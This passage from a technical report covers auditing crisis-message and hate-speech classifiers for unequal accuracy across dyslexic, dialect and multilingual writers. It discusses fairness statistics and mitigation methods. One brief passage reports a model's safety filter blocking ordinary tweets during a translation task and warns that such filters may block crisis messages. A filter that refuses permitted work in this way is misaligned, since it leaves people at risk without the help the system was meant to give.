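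(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured miss rate, n is the number of messages, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the company repeated the test many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

| Group | Missed | Miss rate | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 20 of 200 | 10% | 6.6% to 14.9% |
| Dyslexic writers | 40 of 200 | 20% | 15.0% to 26.1% |

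The intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is real, so an interval for the difference itself is a better check. Here it is about 3 to 17 points. The company can be fairly confident that the classifier misses dyslexic writers more often, but it can't tell whether the gap is small or very large.

With 50 messages per group and the same miss rates, the intervals would be 4.3% to 21.4% and 11.2% to 33.0%, and the true difference could be zero.

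These calculations assume that the messages are independent. If ten dyslexic people wrote 20 messages each, each person's spelling habits would recur across their messages, and the real uncertainty would be larger than calculated. Two hundred writers with one message each would give a more reliable result.

### What equal performance can mean

There are several ways to define equal performance, and a system can pass one and fail another.

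| Measure | Formula, calculated for each group |
|---|---|
| Miss rate | missed crisis messages ÷ all crisis messages |
| False-positive rate | wrongly flagged messages ÷ all non-crisis messages |
| Calibration | of the messages that score s, a share s are real crises |
| Subgroup AUC | probability that a random crisis message scores higher than a random non-crisis message |

Equal miss rates mean the classifier is equally likely to flag people in a crisis whichever group they belong to. Zhu and colleagues call this equal opportunity fairness. Equal calibration means a score has the same meaning for every group. If a classifier gives messages a score of 0.3, about 30% of them should be real crises in each group.

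These goals conflict when groups have different base rates, meaning that crises make up a larger share of one group's messages than another's. In this example, the classifier has a miss rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 2% for both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Real crises | 200 | 100 |
| Crises flagged | 190 | 95 |
| False alarms | 1,996 | 1,998 |
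| Share of flags that are real crises | 8.7% | 4.5% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag is almost twice as likely to be right in group A. The share of flags that are real crises is called precision. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend, gives the equation that connects these quantities:

false-positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

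To raise precision for group B to 8.7% without missing more crises, the company would have to cut that group's false-positive rate from 2% to about 1%. The groups' false-positive rates would then be unequal.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores. A system can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have the same base rate or its predictions are perfect: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for real cases, and equal average scores across groups for everyone else. Even meeting all three approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions.

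A company therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that triggers a second look. That reasoning applies to a crisis banner, but equal false-positive rates matter more for alerts to a relative.

Error rates can differ between groups even when a system handles their writing equally well. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that false-positive rates generally differ when base rates do, even if the predictions are good. Miss rates can differ for a similar reason. If one group hints at suicidal thoughts more often and another states them directly, almost any classifier will miss more crises in the group that hints. The people it misses still go without help, but better handling of their spelling or dialect wouldn't fix the problem.

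### Scores that are too low for one group

AUC measures how well a classifier ranks messages, whatever the threshold. A value of 1 means every crisis message scores above every non-crisis message, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues calculated AUC separately for each group and called the result subgroup AUC in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019).

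A perfect subgroup AUC can hide a high miss rate. In this invented example, the threshold is 0.5:

| Writing | Scores of crisis messages | Scores of ordinary messages | Crises missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.45, 0.20, 0.10 | 0 of 3 |
| Dyslexic | 0.55, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 2 of 3 |

Among the messages from dyslexic users, every crisis message scores above every ordinary one, so the subgroup AUC is 1. But all the scores are lower than those for standard writing, and two of the three crisis messages fall below the threshold.

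Borkan and colleagues' other measures detect this problem by comparing the group's messages with everyone else's. BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") is the probability that a random crisis message from the group scores above a random ordinary message from outside it. Here that is true of seven of the nine pairs, so the value is 0.78. A low BNSP AUC is a sign of missed crisis messages from the group. BPSN AUC compares the group's ordinary messages with everyone else's crisis messages, and a low value is a sign of false alarms.

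Borkan and colleagues tested these measures on toxicity filters. On simple template sentences containing the word "gay", an early version of Google's Perspective filter had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of only 0.57. It separated toxic from harmless sentences that contained the word, but it often scored the harmless ones above toxic sentences about other groups. A later version raised the BPSN AUC to 0.84. The filters showed more bias on real comments than on the template sentences, which is a reason not to rely on templates in a crisis audit. The groups in this study were people mentioned in the comments, not the people who wrote them.

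### Two versions of the same message

Paired messages give a more precise comparison because both versions have the same meaning. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the flag changes when only the form of writing changes. Suppose the company tests 200 crisis messages by dyslexic writers, each in its original spelling and in a corrected version:

| | Original flagged | Original missed |
|---|---|---|
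| Corrected version flagged | 155 | 25 |
| Corrected version missed | 5 | 15 |

The classifier again misses 20 messages in standard spelling and 40 in dyslexic spelling. The flag changes in 30 of the 200 pairs, so the flip rate is 15%.

A flip rate doesn't show which version does worse. It would also be 15% if 15 pairs flipped in each direction. McNemar's test checks for an imbalance. If spelling made no difference, about half the flips should go each way, so the test ignores pairs with the same result and compares the other two numbers:

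(25 − 5)² ÷ (25 + 5) = 13.3

A result this large would occur by chance about 3 times in 10,000 (p = 0.0003). With the same miss rates in two separate sets of 200 messages, it would occur about 50 times in 10,000. Pairing gives stronger evidence here because it removes differences between the messages themselves.

In a paired comparison, the number of flips (messages that one system gets right and the other gets wrong) matters more than the total number of messages. *BanglishDepYT* (2026) used McNemar's test to compare two depression classifiers on 150 Bengali social media comments. One classifier was right on 17 comments that the other got wrong, and wrong on 9 that the other got right. With only 26 differences, a split this uneven could easily be chance (p = 0.17).

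When there are very few flips, the choice of method can change the conclusion. If seven pairs flip one way and one flips the other, the traditional exact version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.07, while the "mid-p" version gives 0.04. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the mid-p version over the exact one. A company should choose its version in advance and treat eight flips as weak evidence either way.

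A model can change its answer when it is given the same text twice, so some flips are not caused by spelling. On multiple-choice questions, *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that reordering the options changed a closed model's answer about as often as simply repeating the question. The AI judge that Stamatis and colleagues used was also inconsistent. Of the 576 conversations it flagged in September, it flagged 318 in only one or two of four runs.

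An audit should run the standard version of each message twice and count how often the flag changes. If it changes in 12% of messages, most of a 15% flip rate is probably noise, although 25 flips in one direction and 5 in the other would still suggest that spelling matters. The audit should also report the miss rate, because a classifier that never flags anything has a flip rate of zero.

### Gaps that appear by chance

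Comparing many groups creates another problem. Even if a system works equally well for everyone, some group will come last in any test, and the gap between the best and worst results tends to grow with the number of groups. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a system with a true error rate of 10% in every group. The table shows the average gap between the best and worst groups, in percentage points:

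| Groups compared | 50 messages per group | 100 per group | 200 per group | 400 per group | 800 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

With ten groups and 100 messages each, a company would typically see a gap of about 9 points even if there were no real difference.

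Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this is a general problem. Six common ways of summarising differences between groups all exaggerate them, especially when some groups are small. For one of them, the variance, which measures how far the groups' results spread around their average, there is a simple correction:

corrected variance = measured variance − average of the groups' squared standard errors

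The squared standard error of a group's miss rate is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the miss rate and n is the number of crisis messages. Suppose a classifier misses 16, 18, 20, 22 and 26 crisis messages in five groups of 200, giving miss rates from 8% to 13%. The measured variance between groups is 3.7 squared percentage points, but sampling noise alone would produce about 4.6, the average of the squared standard errors. Subtracting the noise from the measured variance gives a negative number, which Lum and colleagues round up to zero. The 5-point gap between the highest and lowest miss rates is therefore no larger than chance would produce.

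Bootstrapping, the usual way to put an interval around such a gap, doesn't solve the problem because it adds a second layer of noise. It draws many new samples from the existing data and recalculates the gap each time. In Sabadin and colleagues' simulations with ten groups, intervals meant to have 95% coverage never included a true gap of zero, and included a true gap of 10 points only 64% to 76% of the time. Lum and colleagues developed a "double-corrected" variance that subtracts both layers of noise. Its intervals contained the true value in 93% to over 99% of simulations.

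Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test for the gap between the best and worst groups. Software pools the results from all groups and randomly reassigns them, keeping each group the same size. It records the new gap and repeats this thousands of times. The average of these gaps is the gap to expect if the system served every group equally. The p-value is the share of reassignments with a gap at least as large as the observed one. If several messages come from the same writer or template, the software has to move them together.

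They also calculated that, with a normal error rate of 10%, an audit needs about 200 messages per group for an 80% chance of detecting one group whose error rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 per group. Each comparison needs its own messages. At 200 messages per group, an audit of six groups would need 1,200 crisis messages to compare miss rates and another 1,200 non-crisis messages to compare false alarms. Comparing direct statements and hints separately would take 1,200 more crisis messages.

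### Five hate-speech detectors in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues also propose a full protocol for comparing languages and dialects. Native speakers write or check the messages, and each harmful message is paired with a harmless one that has similar wording. For crisis detection, a pair might be "I'm finna die, don't nobody care" and "my phone finna die". The protocol also includes harmful messages without obvious warning words, messages that mix languages, and romanised text.

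For every group, the company reports the number of messages, the rates of missed crises and false alarms, and a measure of ranking such as AUC. It compares the ranking measure with native speakers' accuracy. The main result is the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, reported alongside the gap expected by chance. The company also states who labelled the messages, keeps the messages out of training data and replaces them regularly as language changes.

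To demonstrate parts of this, Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems on existing collections of hate-speech examples in eleven languages. For each language, they used about 140 hateful statements without slurs, swearing or explicit insults, and at least 418 harmless messages that resembled hate speech. These included messages that quoted hateful remarks to criticise them. The table shows three of the languages, with Hindi in Latin letters:

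| System | Hate missed: English | Arabic | Hindi | Harmless flagged: English | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 60.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 52.7% | 4.3% | 0.0% |
| Toxicity classifier | 42.1% | 51.7% | 18.6% | 51.8% | 43.9% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 15.0% | 49.7% | 72.1% | 41.3% | 43.4% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 8.6% | 63.4% | 77.1% | 26.2% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
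| PolyGuard, 7 billion | 0.7% | 15.9% | 40.0% | 60.7% | 69.0% | 56.7% |

Comparing groups only by false alarms can be misleading, because a system that flags few harmless messages may also miss more hate. The keyword list raised the fewest false alarms in Hindi, but it also missed every hateful message, because its Hindi words are in Devanagari, the usual Hindi script, and matched nothing in Latin letters. All three guard models also flagged fewer harmless messages in Hindi than in any other language, and missed more hate.

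The toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of the hateful Hindi messages, and Sabadin and colleagues conclude that the misses come from particular systems, not from romanised Hindi. But this classifier also flagged 57.7% of the harmless Hindi messages and had an AUC of 0.64, so part of its low miss rate probably comes from flagging most messages.

Larger guard models helped much more in some languages than in others. Across the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi, average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the larger one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. PolyGuard did no better in either language, although its developers trained it on both. A company that upgrades its model could therefore raise its average score while widening the gap between languages.

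PolyGuard flagged more harmless messages in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi.

Native speakers who labelled the messages could judge them with 86% accuracy in Arabic and 92% in Hindi, averaging their accuracy on hateful and harmless messages. Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 were reliably less accurate than native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where native speakers labelled 55% of the harmless messages as hateful.

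For the larger Qwen3Guard, the gap in missed hate between English and Hindi was 68.6 points, well above the 23.5 expected by chance under the permutation test. The largest gap in false alarms was 11.2 points, slightly less than the 11.6 expected by chance, so there was no evidence of a real difference. The chance gap for missed hate was high because each language had only about 20 sentence templates. A crisis test with 200 messages built from 20 templates would have the same weakness.

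These results are about hate speech, so the percentages don't apply to crisis detection. The guard models were also used outside their intended task, which is to judge requests to a chatbot. Two of the three researchers co-founded and help run Tuteliq, which develops systems to detect harmful behaviour online, and the third advises it, so they have an interest in showing that existing detectors fall short. But they tested openly available models, none of them Tuteliq's, and published their code, so others can check the results. Their statistical warning doesn't depend on the hate-speech test, and Lum and colleagues at Twitter had already shown the same bias.

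### Auditing real conversations

Real conversations don't have the artificial wording of test messages, but they contain very few crisis messages. If 0.05% of a group's messages are crisis messages, the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, labellers would have to read about 400,000 randomly chosen messages from that group to find 200.

In addition to their main review of conversations that the AI judge had flagged, Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 conversations with Ash. The sample included conversations that neither the judge nor the classifier had flagged, and the clinicians didn't know what either had decided. They found six conversations that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in each.

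The judge caught all six cases, which is encouraging, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 100%. Stamatis and colleagues also use the "rule of three", under which something that never happens in n cases probably has a true rate no higher than 3/n. With no failures in 600 conversations, the true failure rate is probably no higher than 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the conversations involved a risk, so failures at that limit would affect half of the people who needed help. Six cases are also far too few to compare dyslexic users with anyone else.

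Overall accuracy can hide a high miss rate, as it did for the Arabic helpline calls. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a keyword filter that was about 95% accurate but caught only 33% of toxic comments. The Act, an EU law, requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation but doesn't define the term, so a platform could report only the 95% figure.

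To estimate sensitivity on real messages, a company has to know how many crises are among the messages its classifier didn't flag. In the example near the start of this report, the classifier missed 5 crises among 97,907 unflagged messages. Estimating such a low rate to within 20% would take about 1.9 million randomly chosen messages, according to Wei and colleagues' formula.

Stratified sampling reduces the work. A second model scores the unflagged messages and sorts them into layers by score. Labellers read a random sample from each layer, taking a larger share from layers where missed crises are likely. The company then multiplies the share of crises in each sample by the size of that layer to estimate how many the classifier missed. In this invented example, a group sent 100,000 messages. The classifier flagged 2,000 of them, and labellers confirmed that 80 were real crises.

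| Second model's score | Unflagged messages | Read by labellers | Crises found | Estimated missed crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 500 | 10 | 20 |
| Medium | 7,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 7 |
| Low | 90,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The labellers read 2,500 unflagged messages and found 11 missed crises. The estimated total is 27 missed crises, so sensitivity is 80 ÷ (80 + 27), or about 75%. If the true total were 27, a simple random sample of 2,500 unflagged messages would typically have contained one or none.

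The bottom layer is the main source of uncertainty. If labellers read 1,000 messages from it and find no crises, the rule of three implies that up to 0.3% of the layer, or 270 messages, could still be crises. Sensitivity could then be as low as 21%. Lowering the limit from 270 messages to 9 would require labellers to read 30,000 messages from this layer and still find no crises.

This matters most for people with unusual writing. Wei and colleagues point out that a poor sorting model makes the sampling less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate on average, because people make the final decision. If the sorting model misreads dyslexic spelling in the same way as the classifier, more of the missed crises will be in the bottom layer, where a small sample will usually contain none. A company should therefore read more low-scoring messages from the groups it is worried about, and sort with a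 model that works differently from its classifier.

The savings may also be smaller than in the example. When Wei and colleagues estimated how many personal attacks remained on six Reddit forums, stratified sampling reduced the number of comments to label by 15% to 42%. Attacks made up 1.5% to 7% of the comments, so they were far more common than missed crises.

The shortage is worse for people who belong to more than one group. If 10% of crisis messages come from dyslexic writers and 10% from second-language writers, and the two traits are unrelated, only 1% come from people with both, or about ten in a sample of 1,000. In census data that Lum and colleagues used, many combinations of race and ten-year age band contained just one person. Leaving small groups out makes the statistics tidier but removes the people whose crises may be most likely to be missed. Commissioning test messages is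 more practical for these groups.

A company usually doesn't know which users belong to each group either. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that guessing group membership can bias estimates of the differences between groups. Suppose only 54% of the users a model labels as dyslexic are dyslexic, as in the earlier example based on Rose and Chakraborty's figures. If the true miss rates are 20% for dyslexic users and 10% for others, the measured rate for the labelled group would be about 15%, and the gap would look about half its true size. Guessing could also exaggerate the gap for dyslexic users as a whole, because a model that recognises only the most severe misspellings would select the users whom the classifier misses most.

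## Ways to reduce the differences

The best way to make a crisis classifier work for more kinds of writing is probably to train it on messages that members of each group wrote, with labels from people who understand them. Other remedies are quicker but have drawbacks. A spelling corrector can remove the word that shows the danger, for example, and a lower threshold causes more false alarms.

Researchers have tested most of these remedies on other tasks, such as toxicity detection and sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative), so the gains may be larger or smaller for crisis messages. A company that tries one should measure both missed crises and false flags afterwards. Sabadin and colleagues point out that a change that reduces false flags for one group can also reduce that group's protection.

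### Correcting the spelling first

The simplest remedy is to run a spelling corrector and give the classifier its output. Sperduti and Moreo note that companies commonly do this. According to *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025), correction generally improves classification but can introduce new errors. It works best when a misspelling has one obvious correction, as "evreyone" does. These invented examples show what else can happen:

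| The user types | A corrector might produce | Result |
|---|---|---|
| i feel hoaplis | i feel hopeless | The warning sign becomes readable |
| i feel hope less | i feel hope less | Nothing changes, because every word is correct |
| im finna do it tonight | im fine do it tonight | A statement of intent becomes reassuring |
| i want to unalive myself | i want to alive myself | The slang word for suicide disappears |
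| im going to diy tonight | im going to die tonight | A harmless message becomes alarming |

A corrector also needs a rule for words it can't recognise. Sperduti and Moreo describe three options from a 2019 study of sentiment analysis: leave the word alone, pass it to a more general corrector, or replace it with a neutral word. The last option would be dangerous in crisis detection because the unrecognised word may be the only one that expresses distress.

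A safer design scores both the original message and a spelling-corrected version, then acts on the higher score. In the invented audit of 200 crisis messages by dyslexic writers, the classifier missed 40 in their original spelling and 20 after correction, but only 15 in both versions. Using the higher score would therefore cut the miss rate from 20% to 7.5%. A person corrected those messages, though, and software would recover fewer of the missed ones. False alarms would also rise, because if scoring either version alone wrongly flags 2% of ordinary messages, scoring both would wrongly flag between 2% and 4%.

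A large language model can use context to correct real-word errors, so it might turn "hope less" into "hopeless". But a company that can afford to run one on every message could use it to assess directly whether the user is at risk.

### Translating into standard English

Translation helped most models detect high-risk calls to the Lebanese helpline, and a language model can also rewrite dialect in standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes using Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite 17,495 AAE tweets this way. Only 16 attempts failed, but 10 of those failed because the model's safety filter blocked the tweet. Such filters may block crisis messages much more often than ordinary tweets, so when a translation fails, a company should have the classifier assess the original message.

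Rewriting a message in standard English can also change how a model classifies it. The six models in that study gave the African American English and standard English versions different sentiment labels in 15% to 53% of cases. The study doesn't show which label was right, so we can't tell whether rewriting would correct more errors than it caused.

Translation may also lose some meaning. A translator could turn "I be feeling like ain't nobody gon miss me" into "I feel like nobody will miss me", which no longer shows that the feeling keeps coming back. Scoring both versions would reduce this risk too. The dialect study also objects that translation erases the user's dialect without making the model any better at understanding it.

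### Reading letters instead of word pieces

The harm a typo does depends partly on the tokenizer. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that tokenizers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to typos than those that split them into smaller pieces.

A model can instead read individual characters or bytes, the units computers use to store text. "Hopelses" then still has most of its letters in the right places. But the input becomes much longer, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run.

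*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) presents a way to avoid this problem. A small network reads the letters of each word and combines them into a single representation, which a larger network processes. At sizes of up to 7 billion parameters, these models matched ordinary ones on standard tasks and were significantly more robust to altered text. The model also learned almost twice as fast when trained further on a new language.

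*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) describes a smaller change, which keeps the model's usual tokenizer but builds each token's representation from its bytes, so that tokens with similar spelling start out with similar representations. In a test on 110 pairs of prompts, with and without a typo, a model built this way did better than the standard design on every overall measure. The model had only 124 million parameters, and both designs failed badly on a few prompts with severe typos.

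Existing models may be able to read single characters without retraining. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received Chinese text one character at a time, and its score on a knowledge test fell only from 77.8% to 74.2%. But that text was correctly spelled, and Kaplan and colleagues found that wrong letters did more harm than splitting words into pieces. Changing how a model reads text would therefore solve only part of the problem.

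Sperduti and Moreo also describe an older method that sorts the inner letters of every word alphabetically. "Hopeless" and "hopelses" both become "heelopss", so the model receives the same input for both. On 17 standard tests, word representations trained this way did almost as well as ordinary ones. But "slept" and "spelt" also become identical, and the method doesn't help with "hoaplis" because its letters differ from those in "hopeless". None of these methods fixes errors that produce real words, such as "hope less", because each word is spelled correctly.

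### Training on realistic errors

A developer can copy labelled messages, add misspellings to the copies and train the classifier on both versions. Sperduti and Moreo report that this usually helps. The main weakness is that the classifier may learn to handle only the kinds of error in its training data.

In a 2018 experiment, Heigold and colleagues trained translation and grammar-tagging systems on text with scrambled, swapped or replaced letters. Every system did noticeably worse on kinds of error that were not in its training data. Training on random typos may therefore do little to help someone who spells by sound. Price and Wu's rules for imitating dyslexic errors would make better training data, and messages by dyslexic writers would be better still.

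Real misspellings have an advantage over artificial ones for training because people tend to repeat their own errors and abbreviations. Sperduti and Moreo cite a 2007 study in which simple classifiers handled real errors better, apparently for this reason. A developer should collect several messages from each writer so that the classifier can learn these habits, but keep each writer's messages together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the test would partly measure how well the classifier has learned those writers' spelling.

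The training data should also include dictated messages. In another study in the survey, people read questions aloud and speech-recognition software transcribed them. The transcription errors reduced performance more than natural typing errors did. They lowered the F1 score of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, by about 8 points on a question-answering task.

Training can also push a model to treat two versions of a message alike. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas did this in 2022 for a search system, training it to represent a question and its misspelled copy similarly. Combining this with misspelled training data worked better than either method alone. A crisis classifier could use a similar rule:

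training loss = loss on original + loss on misspelled copy + λ × (difference between their scores)²

The loss measures how wrong the model's answers are, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. The last term penalises the model for scoring the two versions differently, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Developers should leave out pairs in which the error changes the meaning. If they train a model to give "i am now safe" the same score as "i am not safe", it will raise an alarm when someone is safe.

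The same approach works for mixed-language and romanised messages, but the source of the text matters. Sabadin and colleagues tested guard models whose multilingual training data was largely machine-translated from English. That may be one reason the models missed so much hate speech in romanised Hindi, which people write quite differently from a formal translation.

Some companies still use keyword lists, which they can extend with misspellings and slang. In Sabadin and colleagues' test, a larger English list reduced the share of hateful messages missed from 60.7% to 45.7% but raised the share of harmless messages flagged from 52.7% to 70.2%. The added words were common ones such as "people", so an unusual misspelling of "suicide" would probably cause far fewer false alarms, though nobody can list every misspelling in advance.

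### Examples and data from native writers

The easiest way to improve a large model may be to add a few labelled examples to its instructions. Raihan and colleagues tested this on public datasets of social media posts, using five random examples from each. The table shows F1 scores for detecting suicidal thoughts without and with the examples. The last row gives the scores that the datasets' original papers reported for smaller models trained on this task.

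| Model | Thai | Portuguese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 → 0.87 | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.80 → 0.87 | 0.75 → 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.86 → 0.93 | 0.85 → 0.92 | 0.69 → 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.76 → 0.72 | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.82 | 0.41 → 0.51 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.26 → 0.39 | 0.56 → 0.67 | 0.34 → 0.47 | 0.23 → 0.31 |
| Smaller trained model | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

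The examples helped GPT-4o, Claude and Ministral in every language, but they made Gemma much worse in Portuguese. Five random examples can misrepresent the task, so a developer should try several sets.

The smaller trained models did at least as well as the large ones in every language except Spanish, where GPT-4o given examples scored slightly higher. A company with suitable training data therefore doesn't need a large model to detect suicidal thoughts in Thai or Arabic. The comparison may favour the trained models, because a model can learn the quirks of one dataset and then do worse on other text. The original papers may also have tested on different posts.

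Fine-tuning on even a small amount of data can help. Ma and colleagues had only 237 helpline calls for training on the high-risk task, yet fine-tuning raised the number of high-risk calls that AceGPT caught from none to 12 of 18. Fine-tuning also generally improved the open models that Raihan and colleagues tested, but it made Llama 3.2 worse in Bengali.

No study here did the same for English written by dyslexic people or second-language speakers. The Arabic result suggests that a few hundred well-labelled messages from each group would be enough to start.

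### Adapters and steering for dialect

Retraining a whole model for each dialect is expensive, so developers often keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. LoRA is a common method for this. *DiaLLM* (2026) covers adapting models to British, Indian and Australian English. It distinguishes between understanding a dialect and writing in it, and a crisis classifier only has to understand it.

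*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* compares a LoRA adapter with activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it runs and needs no training. The researchers gave each model 7,000 pairs of tweets, one version in AAE and one in standard English, and averaged the difference between the model's internal states. This gave them a "dialect direction". They then identified the four layers that most affected the model's preference between dialects and adjusted the state in each:

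new state = old state + strength × layer weight × dialect direction

The table shows how often each model gave the two versions of a tweet the same sentiment label:

| Model | Unchanged | With LoRA adapter | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 78% | 86% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 79% | 83% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80% | 82% | 85% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 73% | 75% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51% | 56% | 65% |
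| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 55% | 57% | 63% |

Steering did better than the adapter for every model. It also had little effect on most models' standard English or on scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a company might be able to use it for everyone without guessing who speaks AAE. But Phi-3 became clearly less fluent in standard English.

These percentages measure consistency, not accuracy, so a model that labelled every tweet neutral would score 100%. The comparison with LoRA also doesn't fairly test adapters for classification, because the researchers trained theirs to continue text in the matching dialect. An adapter trained on labelled crisis messages might do much better. Steering requires access to a model's internal state, so a company that builds on someone else's closed model can't use it.

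### Earlier attempts to remove dialect bias automatically

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, found that attempts to remove dialect bias from toxicity filters without relabelling the training data mostly didn't work. They tried several methods with a RoBERTa classifier trained on about 86,000 tweets.

In one method, researchers trained a second, simple model whose only input was a tweet's estimated dialect. This model was meant to learn the link between dialect and toxicity so that the main classifier would not, and they discarded it after training. In other methods, they kept only a third of the training tweets, such as those that were hardest for the classifier to label.

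The table shows how often each version wrongly flagged AAE tweets, and how often it flagged tweets, toxic or not, by users who had stated their race.

| Training method | AAE tweets wrongly flagged | Flagged, White authors | Flagged, Black authors | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 5.4 |
| Second model for dialect | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 5.1 |
| Random third of tweets | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% | 5.0 |
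| Hardest third of tweets | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 5.3 |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 3.7 |

Training on the hardest tweets reduced false flags on African American English but barely changed the gap between Black and White authors. Training on a random third of the data narrowed that gap slightly more.

Correcting the labels worked best. The researchers had GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets in the English typical of White users. If a tweet was labeled toxic but a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the label. This changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average. The researchers warn against using the method in real products, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen few varieties of AAE.

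This relabelling could only change toxic labels to harmless ones, so, unsurprisingly, the classifier flagged fewer AAE tweets. A crisis dataset would need corrections in both directions. For example, if annotators marked an AAE message as harmless but its standard English version as a crisis, an AAE speaker should review the label.

Iftimie and Zinn (2025) were somewhat more positive in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, written in December 2020. They found that simple methods could reduce dialect gaps, but that success depended heavily on how developers assembled the training data. Both studies are old, and the 2026 steering results show that changing the model itself can make its labels more consistent across dialects, although steering can't correct a classifier that has learned from wrong labels.

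### Giving smaller groups more weight

Training normally minimises the average loss over all messages. If misspelled messages make up 10% of the data, they contribute about 10% of that average when the errors are similar in size, so training puts little pressure on the model to handle them well. Reweighting gives each message from a smaller group more influence:

weight = number of messages in the smallest group ÷ number of messages in this message's group

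With 9,000 standard messages and 1,000 misspelled ones, each standard message gets a weight of 1/9 and each misspelled one a weight of 1. Both groups then have a total weight of 1,000.

However, weighting reduces how much the model learns from the larger group. By a common statistical measure, the 10,000 weighted messages contain about as much information as 3,600 equally weighted ones. Weighting also can't add spellings that don't appear in the 1,000 misspelled messages.

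Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, goes further by concentrating on whichever group the model currently handles worst. It chooses the model that minimises

the largest value, across groups, of the average loss in that group

In practice, each group has a weight that changes during training:

new weight = old weight × e^(η × group's loss) ÷ the sum of this product over all groups

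The number η controls how fast the weights change. Suppose standard and misspelled messages both start with a weight of 50%, their losses are 0.2 and 0.8, and η is 0.5. After one step, the weights are about 43% and 57%. If the losses stay the same, the next step makes them about 35% and 65%. As the model improves on misspelled messages, their loss falls and their weight stops rising.

If many of a group's labels are wrong, group DRO will push the model to learn the mistakes, because the group's loss stays high. A large model can also memorise a small group's training messages, which makes the group's loss look low even if the model fails on new messages. A company should therefore compare group DRO with ordinary reweighting on messages kept out of training.

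Both methods have a privacy advantage because the finished classifier works without any information about the user's background. The developer does have to know which group each training message belongs to.

### A subgroup-aware model of suicide risk

Afrose, Kazanis and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this kind on suicide risk, using survey answers instead of messages. Their paper, *Subgroup-aware suicide risk prediction via functionally adaptive interaction regularized regression*, analysed answers from 452,344 American adults between 2013 and 2023. The model predicted which of them had thought about, planned or attempted suicide in the past year, as 6.4% had.

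The model uses 33 pieces of information, such as age, recent distress and drug use. Each has a shared effect on the risk score and an adjustment for each group:

effect in a group = shared effect + adjustment for that group

A penalty keeps the adjustments small unless the data support larger ones, so a small group can still benefit from the data on everyone else. The researchers also weighted the data so that each group had equal influence, and combined these weights with the survey's own to represent the US population.

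They then calculated what share of each group's real cases were among the 5% of people with the highest risk scores. The table shows the highest share divided by the lowest, so 1 means no gap.

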